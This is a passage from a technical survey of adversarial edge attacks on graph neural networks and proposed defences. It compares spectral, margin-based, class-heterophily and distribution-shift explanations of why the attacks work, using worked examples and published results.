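Nettack and Metattack choose their edits using a linear GCN with no defence. If SVD-GCN withstands those edits, this shows that it blocks the kind of edge that fools a plain GCN. But an attacker who knows about the truncation would choose different edges, and SVD-GCN should withstand those too if truncation makes the filter stable.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* applies this test to seven defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each. The researchers tuned both the defences and an undefended GCN for robustness to make the comparison fair. Their attacker knew the data, the weights and the defence. They ran several attacks at each budget and used the result of the most harmful one.

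SVD-GCN needed a special attack because the gradient of a singular value decomposition is unstable. The researchers wrote the attacked matrix as A + ΔA and approximated its truncated version by

$$A_r + \Delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and P is the matrix that projects onto the r patterns the defence keeps. P_ii lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how much of an edit at node i survives the truncation. Over all nodes these values add up to r. With 50 patterns and the 2,485 papers in this version of Cora-ML, the average is only 0.02, so the defence would almost erase a typical new edge. Edges between hubs have much higher weights. One version of the attack skips every candidate with a weight below 0.2.

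When attacks targeted the whole test set, SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% under poisoning, with edits to 2.5% of the edges allowed, and to 9% under evasion, with 5% allowed. Guessing at random among the seven topics would give about 14%. The undefended GCN was far more accurate at similar budgets. Even a one-step gradient attack, which was weak against the other defences, worked well against this one. Building a first working version took about three days.

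SVD-GCN still gives some protection against attackers who don't know about the truncation, and a real attacker may not. It partly withstood edits that the researchers had designed for other networks. But its premise that attacks mainly change the small singular values is doubtful even without an adaptive attack, because some effective attacks on the plain GCN also changed the large ones.

SVD-GCN's failure supports the spectral explanation in one respect. The edits that broke it joined nodes of the same class more often than the edits that worked against a plain GCN. The damage therefore seems less likely to come from false evidence from nodes of another class, and more likely to come from distortion of the leading patterns. However, the experiment didn't isolate that distortion.

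GCN-LFR was not among the seven defences. An adaptive evasion attack on it would be easy to run, because at test time GCN-LFR is an ordinary GCN with different weights. An adaptive poisoning attack would require differentiating through the training of both networks.

### The slope of the response as a measure of sensitivity

We can also compare filters by the shape of their response g(λ). When an edit mixes two patterns with similar frequencies, the filter changes by roughly the change in the propagation matrix times the slope |g′(λ)|, by the filter-stability identity.

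*Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses quadratic filters, which are convenient examples. The table gives the filters' slopes, using the Laplacian without self-loops, and each filter's response to the topic pattern when a false edge joins the two triangles. That edge raises the pattern's frequency from 0 to 0.205.

| Filter | g(λ) | Slope at λ = 0, 1, 2 | Response to the topic pattern |
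|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of N | (1 − λ)² | 2, 0, 2 | 1 → 0.63 |
| Convex low-pass | (1 − λ/2)² | 1, ½, 0 | 1 → 0.81 |
| Concave low-pass | 1 − λ²/4 | 0, ½, 1 | 1 → 0.99 |
| Mid-pass | λ(2 − λ) | 2, 0, 2 | 0 → 0.37 |
| No mixing | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 → 1 |

The slope at λ = 0 correctly predicts the order in which the edge affects the low-pass filters. The edge hardly affects the concave filter, but that filter also removes less noise. In the separate triangles, where the noise has λ = 1.5, the concave filter passes 44% of it, compared with 25% for two layers of N and 6% for the convex filter.

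A filter with a small slope can still be a poor defence. The last filter in the table has zero slope everywhere, so no edge edit can affect it, but it ignores the graph, which greatly reduces accuracy on Cora. Slope also depends on the scale of the response. Multiplying g by ten multiplies the slope by ten, but smaller weights can cancel this without changing any predicted labels. Filters are therefore comparable only when scaled to the same maximum response.

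The slope also doesn't measure how much the response changes between distant frequencies. When an attacker rewired the two pairs, the class signal moved from λ = 0 to λ = 2 (without self-loops). Two layers of N have their steepest slope at both of those frequencies, but their response is 1 at each, so the filter doesn't change. SVD-GCN's response jumps at the cut-off, where the slope is unbounded, but the adaptive attack didn't need to exploit that jump to succeed. It added edges that the leading patterns could represent, and those patterns hardly turned.

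Finally, the slope doesn't account for the features, the weights or the labels. The mid-pass filter in the table equals I − N², so any edit changes it by as much as it changes N², with the opposite sign. If one of these two filters proves more robust, the reason must be the signals that the filter passes, including the node's own features, which the I term preserves, rather than the size of the filter change.

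### Filters learned under attack

Instead of choosing a response by hand, a defender can let training find one. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, attack the graph afresh at each training step, so that the network learns to classify nodes despite the edits. They used a network called GPRGNN, which first computes class scores H from each node's features alone and then mixes them:

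$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,S^k H\Big).$$

Training sets the coefficients γ_k, which determine the filter response Σγ_kμᵏ. APPNP, a similar network, mixes in the same way but with fixed coefficients, so it is a good control.

In these experiments, the test nodes were kept out of the graph during training. Earlier studies of adversarial training had left them in, which can let a network appear perfectly robust by memorising its predictions for the clean graph. GPRGNN did almost exactly this when it was trained with the test nodes left in.

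Their main attacks were adaptive evasion attacks. PR-BCD limits only the total number of edits, while LR-BCD also limits the edits at each node, usually to half its degree. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer before and after LR-BCD with a 25% budget, where adversarial training used the same kind of attack:

| Network | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% |
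| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| APPNP | Ordinary | 72.2% | 48.3% |
| APPNP | Adversarial | 71.2% | 56.4% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% |

The networks with adversarial training also learned from guessed labels for the unlabelled nodes, which may account for part of their gain. But APPNP and GPRGNN both used guessed labels, and GPRGNN still scored 13.7 points higher. With ordinary training, the gap was only 2.5 points. This is the best evidence from these tests that a filter's response affects robustness, because the two networks differ mainly in whether training can adjust that response.

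The learned filter responses depended on the attack used in training. With per-node limits on the attack, the filter on Citeseer stayed roughly low-pass but let through more of the spectrum. Without them, it became high-pass. On a small social network, the filter trained without limits made almost no use of the edges. This makes sense when an attacker can replace a node's entire neighbourhood, but it loses most of the benefit of having a graph.

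Gosch and colleagues note that the robust filter trained with limits conflicts with the stability result of Gama and colleagues, which requires a flatter response at high frequencies. The stability result doesn't cover attacks, so both can hold, but the conflict is another reason not to rank defences by slope.

Some of the gain may come from the nodes' own features. The γ₀ term passes every frequency equally, which amounts to using a node's own class scores, so a learned response can shift weight onto the features. A certification test suggests that this happened. The test classifies many random versions of the graph, takes a majority vote, and guarantees the winning label against a given number of edits. Each random version drops 60% of the edges and adds each missing one with a probability of 1%. In a version of Citeseer with about 2,100 papers, this gives each paper around 21 random links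 and leaves it one or two true ones.

The adversarially trained GPRGNN still classified 72.3% of the papers correctly by majority vote, almost as many as on the intact graph, while the GCN classified 38.3% correctly. With so little of the true graph left, GPRGNN probably relied mostly on the papers' own words. For 69.1% of the papers, GPRGNN's vote was correct and would have stayed correct after any three edge insertions, compared with 1.7% for the GCN. This guarantee is much stronger evidence of robustness than correct predictions under a few attacks, but it doesn't show that the network had learned a stable way to use the edges.

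### Linking nodes at a distance, and pruning links

Graph powering changes which nodes count as neighbours. Jin, Chang and colleagues, in *Power up! Robust Graph Convolutional Network via Graph Powering*, point out that taking powers of the Laplacian leaves its eigenvectors as they were. They instead build a matrix A^[k] that links two nodes when their shortest path has exactly k steps, and replace the adjacency matrix with

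$$\theta_0A^{[0]}+\theta_1A^{[1]}+\dots+\theta_rA^{[r]},$$

with learned coefficients θ_k. They prove that for a type of random graph with two communities, the two leading eigenvectors of this matrix reveal the communities, provided that r grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In practice they used values of r from 2 to 4.

They trained on clean graphs and tested against five evasion attacks, including DICE and both versions of Metattack. Their methods generally did better than a GCN, but none of the attacks was adapted to the new matrix. The gains were also modest. On Cora, with 10% of the edges attacked, all the methods in their main comparison were within about three points of each other.

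The network with the new matrix, called VPN, also deletes links between nodes whose features are far apart, so its gain could come from this pruning, much as in GNNGuard. Another method from the same paper, r-GCN, trains one set of weights on several powered graphs without pruning. Its gain is easier to interpret, but it is stronger evidence of better weights than of a better filter. In a separate test on random graphs with uninformative features, VPN did better than competing methods, so the new matrix can help even without useful features, but that test involved no attack.

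An adaptive attacker might be effective against powering by linking the target to a well-connected paper. In Cora, one link to the best-connected paper would place up to 168 more papers two steps from the target. The researchers suspected that such links made Pubmed harder to defend.

Pruning can also use a spectral score. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, deleted the 20% of Citeseer's edges that scored as least robust, then added false edges between classes. These are the test accuracies:

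| False edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| About 15% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Accuracy on the pruned graph barely falls under attack, but only because it starts lower. It is higher than on the original graph only at the largest attack budget, by one paper in a thousand. Wang chose the false edges using the original graph and added the same edges to both graphs, so the attack was not adapted to the pruning.

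### Even-hop, mid-pass and quadratic filters

An even-hop filter uses only even powers of N, so a node's output depends on its own features and those of nodes reached by walks with an even number of steps. In a two-class graph where every edge joins opposite classes, these walks would always end in the node's own class, so the filter would work as well as on a graph where every edge joins nodes of the same class.

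In the extreme case of the rewired pairs, each node has one partner, so a two-step walk returns to its start and N² = I both before and after the attack. The even-hop filter therefore preserves the full class signal, whereas one layer of S erased it. But the filter does not use the partner's features, so even here the protection comes from the node's own features.

Yan and colleagues compared EvenNet, which uses only even hops, with other networks on clean graphs. On the heterophilous Squirrel graph, EvenNet scored 49.7% and a GCN scored 29.1%. But they didn't include EvenNet in their attack test, so these scores don't show how well skipping odd hops protects against attacks. The evidence for mid-pass filters is also limited, because Huang and colleagues' result on Film came from a low-pass setting.

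Yan and colleagues' own network, DCQ-GNN, runs low-pass, mid-pass and high-pass quadratic filters side by side, together with an all-pass channel that keeps the raw features. A learned gate then chooses how much of each channel to use at each node. They attacked it only with DICE, on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science:

| Network | Clean | 1% edited | 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
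| GCN | 82.0% | 75.7% | 60.6% |
| JacobiConv | 83.1% | 80.2% | 69.7% |
| BernNet | 83.8% | 77.0% | 71.9% |
| DCQ-GNN | 85.5% | 84.3% | 77.6% |

JacobiConv and BernNet use polynomial filters of higher degree. DCQ-GNN's lead is large, but DICE is a weak test because it chooses edits without using the network under attack. Oddly, editing 1% of the edges with DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by over six points, while editing 5% lowered a GCN's accuracy by only about two points on Cora in Lin and colleagues' evasion test. In Gosch and colleagues' experiments on WikiCS, with different training data, LR-BCD with a 10% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy by 32 points, so an adaptive attack would probably be a much harder test for DCQ-GNN too.

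Yan and colleagues attribute the robustness to a cancellation. They consider a false edge between a target u and a node v whose neighbours resemble it, and argue that the two-step term of the filter 2L − L² cancels the features that u receives from v. But expanding the filter gives

$$2L-L^2=I-N^2 ,$$

which is the mid-pass filter from the slope table and has no one-step term to cancel. The two-step term brings in the features of v's neighbours with a minus sign. Together they add about −x_v/√(d_u d_v) to the target's output, which is as large as the direct contribution of v in a one-layer filter. Another channel could offset this, but only if the learned weights happened to balance.

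The raw features are a simpler possible explanation for the lead. On WikiCS, the gate gave the most weight to the low-pass and all-pass channels, so the network was relying heavily on the articles' own features. Yan and colleagues removed each channel in turn, but only on clean graphs. Removing the all-pass channel lowered the WikiCS score by 1.3 points. Repeating the test on attacked graphs would show how much each channel contributes to robustness. If the lead disappeared without the all-pass channel but survived without the mid-pass one, the features would explain it better than the shape of the filter.

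## How to tell whether a changed filter will change a label

The spectral explanation's third claim is that changed node representations produce wrong labels. A correctly labeled node becomes mislabeled only if the change at that node raises a wrong class's score above the correct class's score. Whether that happens depends on the size and direction of the change and on the node's starting scores.

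### The margin

In a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, the class scores are S²XW. Let w_c be the column of W for the correct class and w_r the column for a rival class. Node v's margin over that rival is the difference between the two scores:

$$m=[S^2X(w_c-w_r)]_v .$$

If E = S′² − S² and the weights stay fixed, the rival overtakes the correct class when

$$[E\,X\,(w_r-w_c)]_v>m .$$

The left side contains only row v of E, so changes elsewhere in the filter don't affect it. It also depends only on the difference between two classes' scores. Suppose a node scores 3 for the correct class and 1 for the rival, a margin of 2. An edit that adds 5 to both scores changes the output by a length of 7.07 but leaves the softmax probabilities the same. An edit that subtracts 1.1 from the first score and adds 1.1 to the second changes the output by only 1.56 but flips the label.

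If a node's margin is m, a change shorter than m/√2 cannot flip its label. If the changes at all the nodes have a combined length D (the square root of the sum of their squared lengths), at most 2D²/m² nodes with margins of m or more can flip. The actual number may be lower, because an attacker could concentrate the whole change on one node and cause only one error.

Attackers run into the same problem when they maximise a loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, lowering that probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label but adds only 0.04 to the loss, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 2.3 even though the label was already wrong. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, often saw the loss rise on large graphs while accuracy stayed the same. When they attacked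 a one-layer GCN on Pubmed with a 1% budget, maximising cross-entropy directed many of the edits at nodes that the network already misclassified.

The Carlini–Wagner loss, which PGD-C&W uses, can fail in the opposite way. It does not prioritize nodes near the decision boundary, so in the worst case an attack could spend its whole budget on confidently classified nodes without flipping any. Geisler and colleagues replaced these losses with ones such as the hyperbolic tangent of the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class. This function is steepest where the two scores tie and flattens on either side. The new losses could double an attack's strength with the same number of edits, just by directing them to different nodes.

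### The average change in the output

The earlier stability bounds allow for the worst possible signal. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* replaces that signal with an average over the signals that the graph is likely to carry. Let x be a random signal, and let K be the matrix whose entry K_ij is the average of x_i x_j. K records how the values at different nodes vary together. If E is the filter change, the output changes by Ex, and its squared length is

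$$\lVert Ex\rVert^2=x^\top E^\top E\,x=\sum_{i,j}x_ix_j\,(E^\top E)_{ij}.$$

Only x is random, so taking the average replaces each x_i x_j with K_ij:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Ex\rVert^2=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}(E^\top E)_{ij}=\operatorname{trace}(E\,K\,E^\top).$$

This is exact for any linear filter. The two triangles show how much K matters. When an edge joins them, one layer's output changes by these amounts, for signals of length one:

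| Signal | Squared change in the output |
|---|---|
| Same value on all six nodes | 0.003 |
| Random direction, on average | 0.026 |
| Opposite values on the two triangles | 0.061 |
| Worst possible signal | 0.119 |

E is the same in every row, but the edge changes the topic signal 18 times as much as the constant one.

For a real dataset, we can estimate K by averaging over the p columns of the feature matrix X, which gives K = XXᵀ/p. The trace is then ‖EX‖²/p, using the Frobenius norm, so it measures how much the filtered features change. Unlike spectral distance, it depends on the eigenvectors and the features.

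The trace is a sum over nodes, with entry (v, v) of EKEᵀ giving the average squared change at node v. This lets us bring the margin back in. If the feature columns are independent and have mean zero, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(\text{v's score gap to } r \text{ changes by at least } m)\le\frac{\lVert w_c-w_r\rVert^2\,(EKE^\top)_{vv}}{m^2}.$$

Cora's word features satisfy neither condition, so the formula is only a rough guide for that dataset. But it shows that the trace leaves out the weights, the margin and how the change is distributed over the nodes.

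The paper also gives a bound for networks with several layers, but the proof wrongly bounds the squared length of a sum by the sum of the squared lengths, omitting the cross term. A counterexample is two fully connected groups of ten nodes, with each node then linked to one partner in the other group. A signal with opposite values on the two groups shrinks to 9/11 of its size after one layer and 81/121 after two. For a signal of length one, the squared change after two layers is 0.109, which exceeds the bound of 0.066 for a linear network with identity weights. The mistake does not affect the exact formula for a single filter.

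### Self terms, coupling terms and DICE

To see which edits make the trace large, the paper uses a simpler filter, the adjacency matrix A, which gives each node the sum of its neighbours' values. Let σ_uv be +1 if the attacker adds the edge uv and −1 if the attacker deletes it. Node u's output then changes by the sum of σ_uv x_v over its edited links. Squaring this, averaging and adding up over the nodes gives

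$$\sum_{uv}(K_{uu}+K_{vv})+2\sum_{uv,\;uv'}\sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'} .$$

The first sum contains one self term for each edited edge, and these terms are never negative. The second contains one coupling term for each pair of edits that share a node u. A coupling term is positive if the attacker makes the same kind of edit to two nodes with similar signals, or opposite kinds of edit to two nodes with opposing signals.

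Suppose genetics papers have the value +1 and robotics papers −1. If an attacker links a genetics paper to a robotics paper and deletes its link to another genetics paper, the first paper's output changes by −1 − 1 = −2. The squared change is 4, with 2 from the self terms and 2 from the coupling. DICE makes this kind of edit, and the paper that gives the formula presents it as a rigorous justification for DICE.

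The formula explains only part of DICE's success. If the attacker instead adds a link to a genetics paper and deletes one to a robotics paper, the output changes by +2. The self and coupling terms are the same as before, but this edit makes the target genetics paper easier to classify. The terms therefore explain why edits that pull a node in one direction change its output more than edits that cancel, but not whether that direction is harmful.

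Coupling also matters less for DICE than this example suggests, because DICE scatters its edits. Among 263 random edits on Cora's 2,708 nodes, only about 50 pairs of edits would share a node. If every K_vv were 1, coupling could add at most about a fifth to the self terms.

A better reason for DICE's success comes from the division by degree, which A lacks. A GCN layer is roughly an average. If a node averages n values with mean a, adding a value b changes the mean by

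$$\frac{b-a}{n+1}.$$

Adding a neighbour from the node's own class barely changes the neighbourhood average, but adding one from another class moves it a lot towards the wrong class. So in a GCN, the larger change tends to be the harmful one, at least for insertions. Deleting one of several equal values leaves their average unchanged, which suggests that many of DICE's deletions have little effect, since it deletes edges between nodes of the same class.

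### Prob-PGD

The paper's attack, Prob-PGD, searches for the edits that maximise trace(EKEᵀ). Like SPAC, it takes gradient steps on fractional flips, but it finishes by making the flips with the largest values. It needs the graph and the features but no labels or weights. The baselines are random edits and Wst-PGD, which uses the same search to maximise the worst-case change.

The table gives the average accuracy of ten networks of each design, trained on clean graphs and then left fixed. The numbers in brackets are the lengths of the output changes. The GIN is a simplified version with one weight matrix per layer. MUTAG and ENZYMES (a set of 600 proteins) have one label per graph.

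| Data and network | Clean | Random edits | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 80.1% | 78.3% (93) | 78.5% (97) | 77.9% (106) |
| Cora, SGC | 80.3% | 78.1% (136) | 78.3% (151) | 77.5% (160) |
| Cora, GIN | 74.9% | 71.8% (974) | 73.8% (16,901) | 56.7% (43,565) |
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0% | 73.2% (2.2) | 69.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (3.1) |
| MUTAG, GIN | 82.9% | 70.5% (29) | 76.3% (37) | 76.6% (96) |
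| ENZYMES, GCN | 56.3% | 49.6% (15) | 52.6% (12) | 44.3% (18) |

On Cora, each attack made 1,000 edits, equal to 18% of the number of edges. Prob-PGD changed the GCN's output 14% more than random edits did, but accuracy was only 0.4 points lower, which is within the reported variation. SPAC lowered a GCN's accuracy by 3.6 points with about a quarter as many edits, though in a separate experiment with different networks. Using the features and eigenvectors to maximise the total change therefore doesn't seem to have produced a stronger attack than using spectral distance did.

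The GIN lost far more accuracy, probably because it doesn't divide by degree, so extra links can make a node's output very large. Even for the GIN, the size of the output change doesn't reliably predict the loss of accuracy. On Cora, Wst-PGD changed the GIN's output 17 times as much as random edits did, but lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for random edits. Wst-PGD may have concentrated the change on a few nodes, each of which can add only one wrong label. The paper doesn't break the change down by node, so we can't check.

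MUTAG gives the most dramatic result, but the attack can change more than the 5% of edges stated in the main text. The appendix sets the limit at 5% of n², where n is the number of atoms. For a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, that allows 16 edits, or eight if the count includes each pair twice, whereas 5% of the bonds would be one edit.

Random edits changed the GCN's output on MUTAG about 70% as much as Prob-PGD did, but its accuracy rose by three points. Under Prob-PGD, accuracy fell to 42.9%, lower than always choosing the more common class would score. A moderately larger change in output can hardly explain this gap unless its direction also differed. The GCN keeps only the largest value of each feature across all atoms, so a few altered atoms may have pushed many molecules across the same boundary. Prob-PGD changed the GIN's output over three times as much as random edits did but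 harmed its accuracy less.

A more informative experiment would record the percentage by which each node's margin falls. A node's label flips when its margin falls by more than 100%. If Prob-PGD reduced the margins of most Cora papers by 30%, that would explain why it makes a large total change but lowers accuracy only slightly.

### Edges between classes

A simpler explanation of the attacks, which doesn't involve frequencies, is that false edges do harm because they join nodes of different classes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove a version of this for a linear two-layer network, assuming that nearby nodes have equal degrees and that features consist of the class plus a constant. They show that on a homophilous graph, a single edit can lower the target's margin only by making the target's surroundings more heterophilous.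 They also state that some edits make the surroundings more heterophilous without lowering the margin.

When Nettack made one edit per target, every effective edit on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed made the graph more heterophilous, and nearly all were insertions. FB100 is a social network with two classes, and 53% of its edges join nodes of the same class. Only half of the effective edits there joined nodes with different true classes, but all of them joined nodes that a GCN had put in different classes.

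The perfect fit of the predicted classes is weak evidence for a separate cause. Nettack picks the edit that most favours a wrong class in a linear GCN, so it tends to select neighbours whose scores point to that class. A node's predicted class summarises those scores, so the finding mostly restates the margin condition in terms of labels.

On a homophilous graph, the class account and the spectral account also overlap, because an edge between two classes raises the frequency of the smooth signal that separates them. To tell the accounts apart, we can keep the edge and change the labels. If both triangles belong to the same class, joining them gives the same E and the same spectral distance as before. But every node now starts at +1, and after one layer the values lie between 0.955 and 1.077, so the edge does no damage. We can therefore distinguish this edge from a harmful one by class but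 not by spectral distance.

An experimenter could run a similar test on Cora by adding edges between distant groups of papers on the same topic. The comparison would be edges that join different topics but have the same spectral distance and endpoint degrees. If only the edges between topics caused errors, spectral distance would add little to the explanation based on class.

The class account also does not by itself explain why edges that all join different classes do unequal harm. DICE adds many such edges but does much less damage than Metattack. Degree explains some of the variation, and Zhu and colleagues include it in their theorem for heterophilous graphs. For example, if there are five classes and the target has ten links, adding a link to a node of the target's own class can do harm when that node has at least seven links and very few of them go to its own class. For a node with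 20 links, the share must be below about 8%. After one layer, such a node mostly carries evidence about other classes, so its own label is misleading. The Nettack experiments hardly tested this case, because on the two graphs with little or no homophily the attack connected targets almost entirely to nodes with one or two links.

The theory also suggests defending a network by processing a node's own features separately from its neighbours'. After Nettack poisoned Cora, making as many edits for each target as the target had links, a GCN classified 18% of the targets correctly. GraphSAGE and H₂GCN, which use separate processing, classified 37% and 39% correctly. GPRGNN also has a separate term for a node's own features, but it reached only 22%. Separate processing can help only if training gives the node's own features enough weight.

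### One outlier in an average

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, attribute the vulnerability to averaging itself. They use the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics of the smallest share of false values that can push a result arbitrarily far. For a node that averages n values, including its own, adding one false value is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/(n + 1). For the median it is 1/2.

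A paper with three links has four values to average, its own and its three neighbours'. If all four are 1 and an attacker adds a neighbour with the value −100, the mean falls to −19.2 but the median stays at 1. According to Chen and colleagues, insertions do more harm than deletions because deleting links can't produce an arbitrarily large value.

They also tried every possible single edit at every node of a trained GCN. On Cora, 79.6% of nodes changed predicted class under at least one added edge, and 14.3% did so under at least one deletion. No node was vulnerable only to deletion. These figures count any change of class, even at nodes the network had already misclassified. Still, they show that most nodes' margins are small compared with the effect of the best single edit. A typical edit has much less effect, since 1,000 random edits on Cora lowered a GCN's accuracy by only about two points.

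In a GCN, averaging and filtering are the same operation, so much of this account describes the same fact as the spectral one. But the breakdown point is a poor measure of how vulnerable a node is. Real features are finite, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the damage depends on the size and weight of the false value and on the node's margin. The breakdown point also falls as a node gains neighbours, which would make well-connected nodes the most fragile, but Ngo and colleagues' benchmark found the opposite. And because it is the same for any positive weight, it can't explain why a false neighbour with few links does more harm than a hub.

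Replacing the average is a more useful test. Chen and colleagues built a GCN that takes the median of each feature over a node's neighbourhood. They multiplied its accuracy after q Nettack edits by q and summed the results for q from one to five, so a perfect score is 15. On Cora, the median raised the score from 2.05 to 4.59, with no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. On Pubmed, the score rose from 1.14 to 3.71.

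The median isn't linear, so it has no frequency response g(λ). When an edge joins the two triangles, node 3 aggregates the values 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their median is 1, so the topic signal stays at 1, whereas the GCN reduces it to 0.577. The spectral account can describe how the GCN weakens the signal here, but it can't directly describe the median network, which still makes many errors under attack. The margin condition applies to both networks if we replace EXW with the actual change in the scores.

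The gain may have two other sources. The median ignores the degree weights in S, so poorly connected neighbours lose their extra influence. Testing a network that takes an unweighted mean would show how much of the gain comes from this. Nettack also chose its edits using a linear GCN, and an attack designed for the median would probably do better against it.

### A shift between training and test nodes

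Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, trace the damage to a difference between the training nodes and the test nodes. They average the features over each node's neighbourhood and compare the distributions of these averages in the two groups. Their measure of the shift is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x\mid y),\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x\mid y)\big),$$

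where C is the number of classes, x̃ is a neighbourhood average, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A classifier trained on one distribution may do badly on the other.

In an evasion attack, the weights are fixed and only the test nodes' averages matter. Since SX is also a set of weighted neighbourhood averages, the shift is then largely another description of the change EX. It has the same weakness as that measure, because a divergence doesn't distinguish between directions and so also increases when test nodes move further into the correct class's region.

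The account predicts that the location of the training labels matters in poisoning. Spectral distance gives no basis for this prediction. Li and colleagues used 10% of Cora's nodes for training and let Metattack change 5% of the edges. Of its 253 edits, 251 (99%) touched a training node, compared with about 19% of random node pairs. When they increased the training share to 90%, Metattack's edits shifted towards the test nodes, and with a 10% budget it cut a GCN's accuracy from 93.7% to 79.4%. A version of PGD that kept editing around the training nodes left accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.5%.

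In one experiment, they made Metattack's edges between training and test nodes carry information in only one direction. When only the training nodes received information through these edges, the attack did more damage than the original. When only the test nodes received it, the attack did much less damage. Both versions come from the same undirected edits, so any measure computed from that undirected graph gives them the same score.

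This also helps explain why DICE is weak at poisoning. DICE spreads its edits over the whole graph, so it may shift the training and test nodes in the same direction. Li and colleagues made DICE stronger by aiming its edits at the smaller of the two groups, and they found a matching effect in defence. After Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, GNNGuard reached 72.0% accuracy when it cleaned the whole graph and 75.9% when it cleaned only the links around training nodes.

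### When the weights change too

If a poisoned graph leads training to the weights W′ instead of W, the scores of a linear two-layer GCN change by

$$S'^2XW'-S^2XW=E\,X\,W+S'^2X\,(W'-W).$$

The stability bounds, the trace formula and the margin condition hold the weights fixed, so they cover only EXW. If the network is retrained after an edit, the edit can change a test node's label without changing that node's row of S², because it can change the weights learned from a distant training node.

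In their weight-swapping test on Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann also tried the poisoned weights on the poisoned graph, which gave the lowest accuracy of the four combinations:

| | Clean weights | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 85% | 52% |
| Poisoned graph | 83% | 40% |

The edited graph lowers accuracy by two points with clean weights and by twelve with poisoned weights. The damage from the edits and the damage from the poisoned weights therefore don't simply add up, and a fixed-filter test with clean weights would understate the changed filter's effect on the poisoned network. The poisoned weights may leave smaller margins, so that the same edits flip more labels, but these accuracies aren't enough to confirm that.

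An attacker who ignores how edge changes affect the trained weights also does much less damage. Zügner and Günnemann tested a version of Metattack whose gradient leaves out an edge's effect on training. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, it raised the GCN's error rate by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the full method.

In simple cases, there is a bound on the change in the weights, but it isn't very useful. SGC with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has a single best set of weights, and the distance between W and W′ is at most the size of the new training loss's gradient at W divided by the strength of the penalty. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* used a decay of 0.0005 on Cora, which makes the bound 2,000 times the size of the gradient. A GCN with a ReLU has no such guarantee, because its loss can have several minima and a small edit may lead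 training to a different one.
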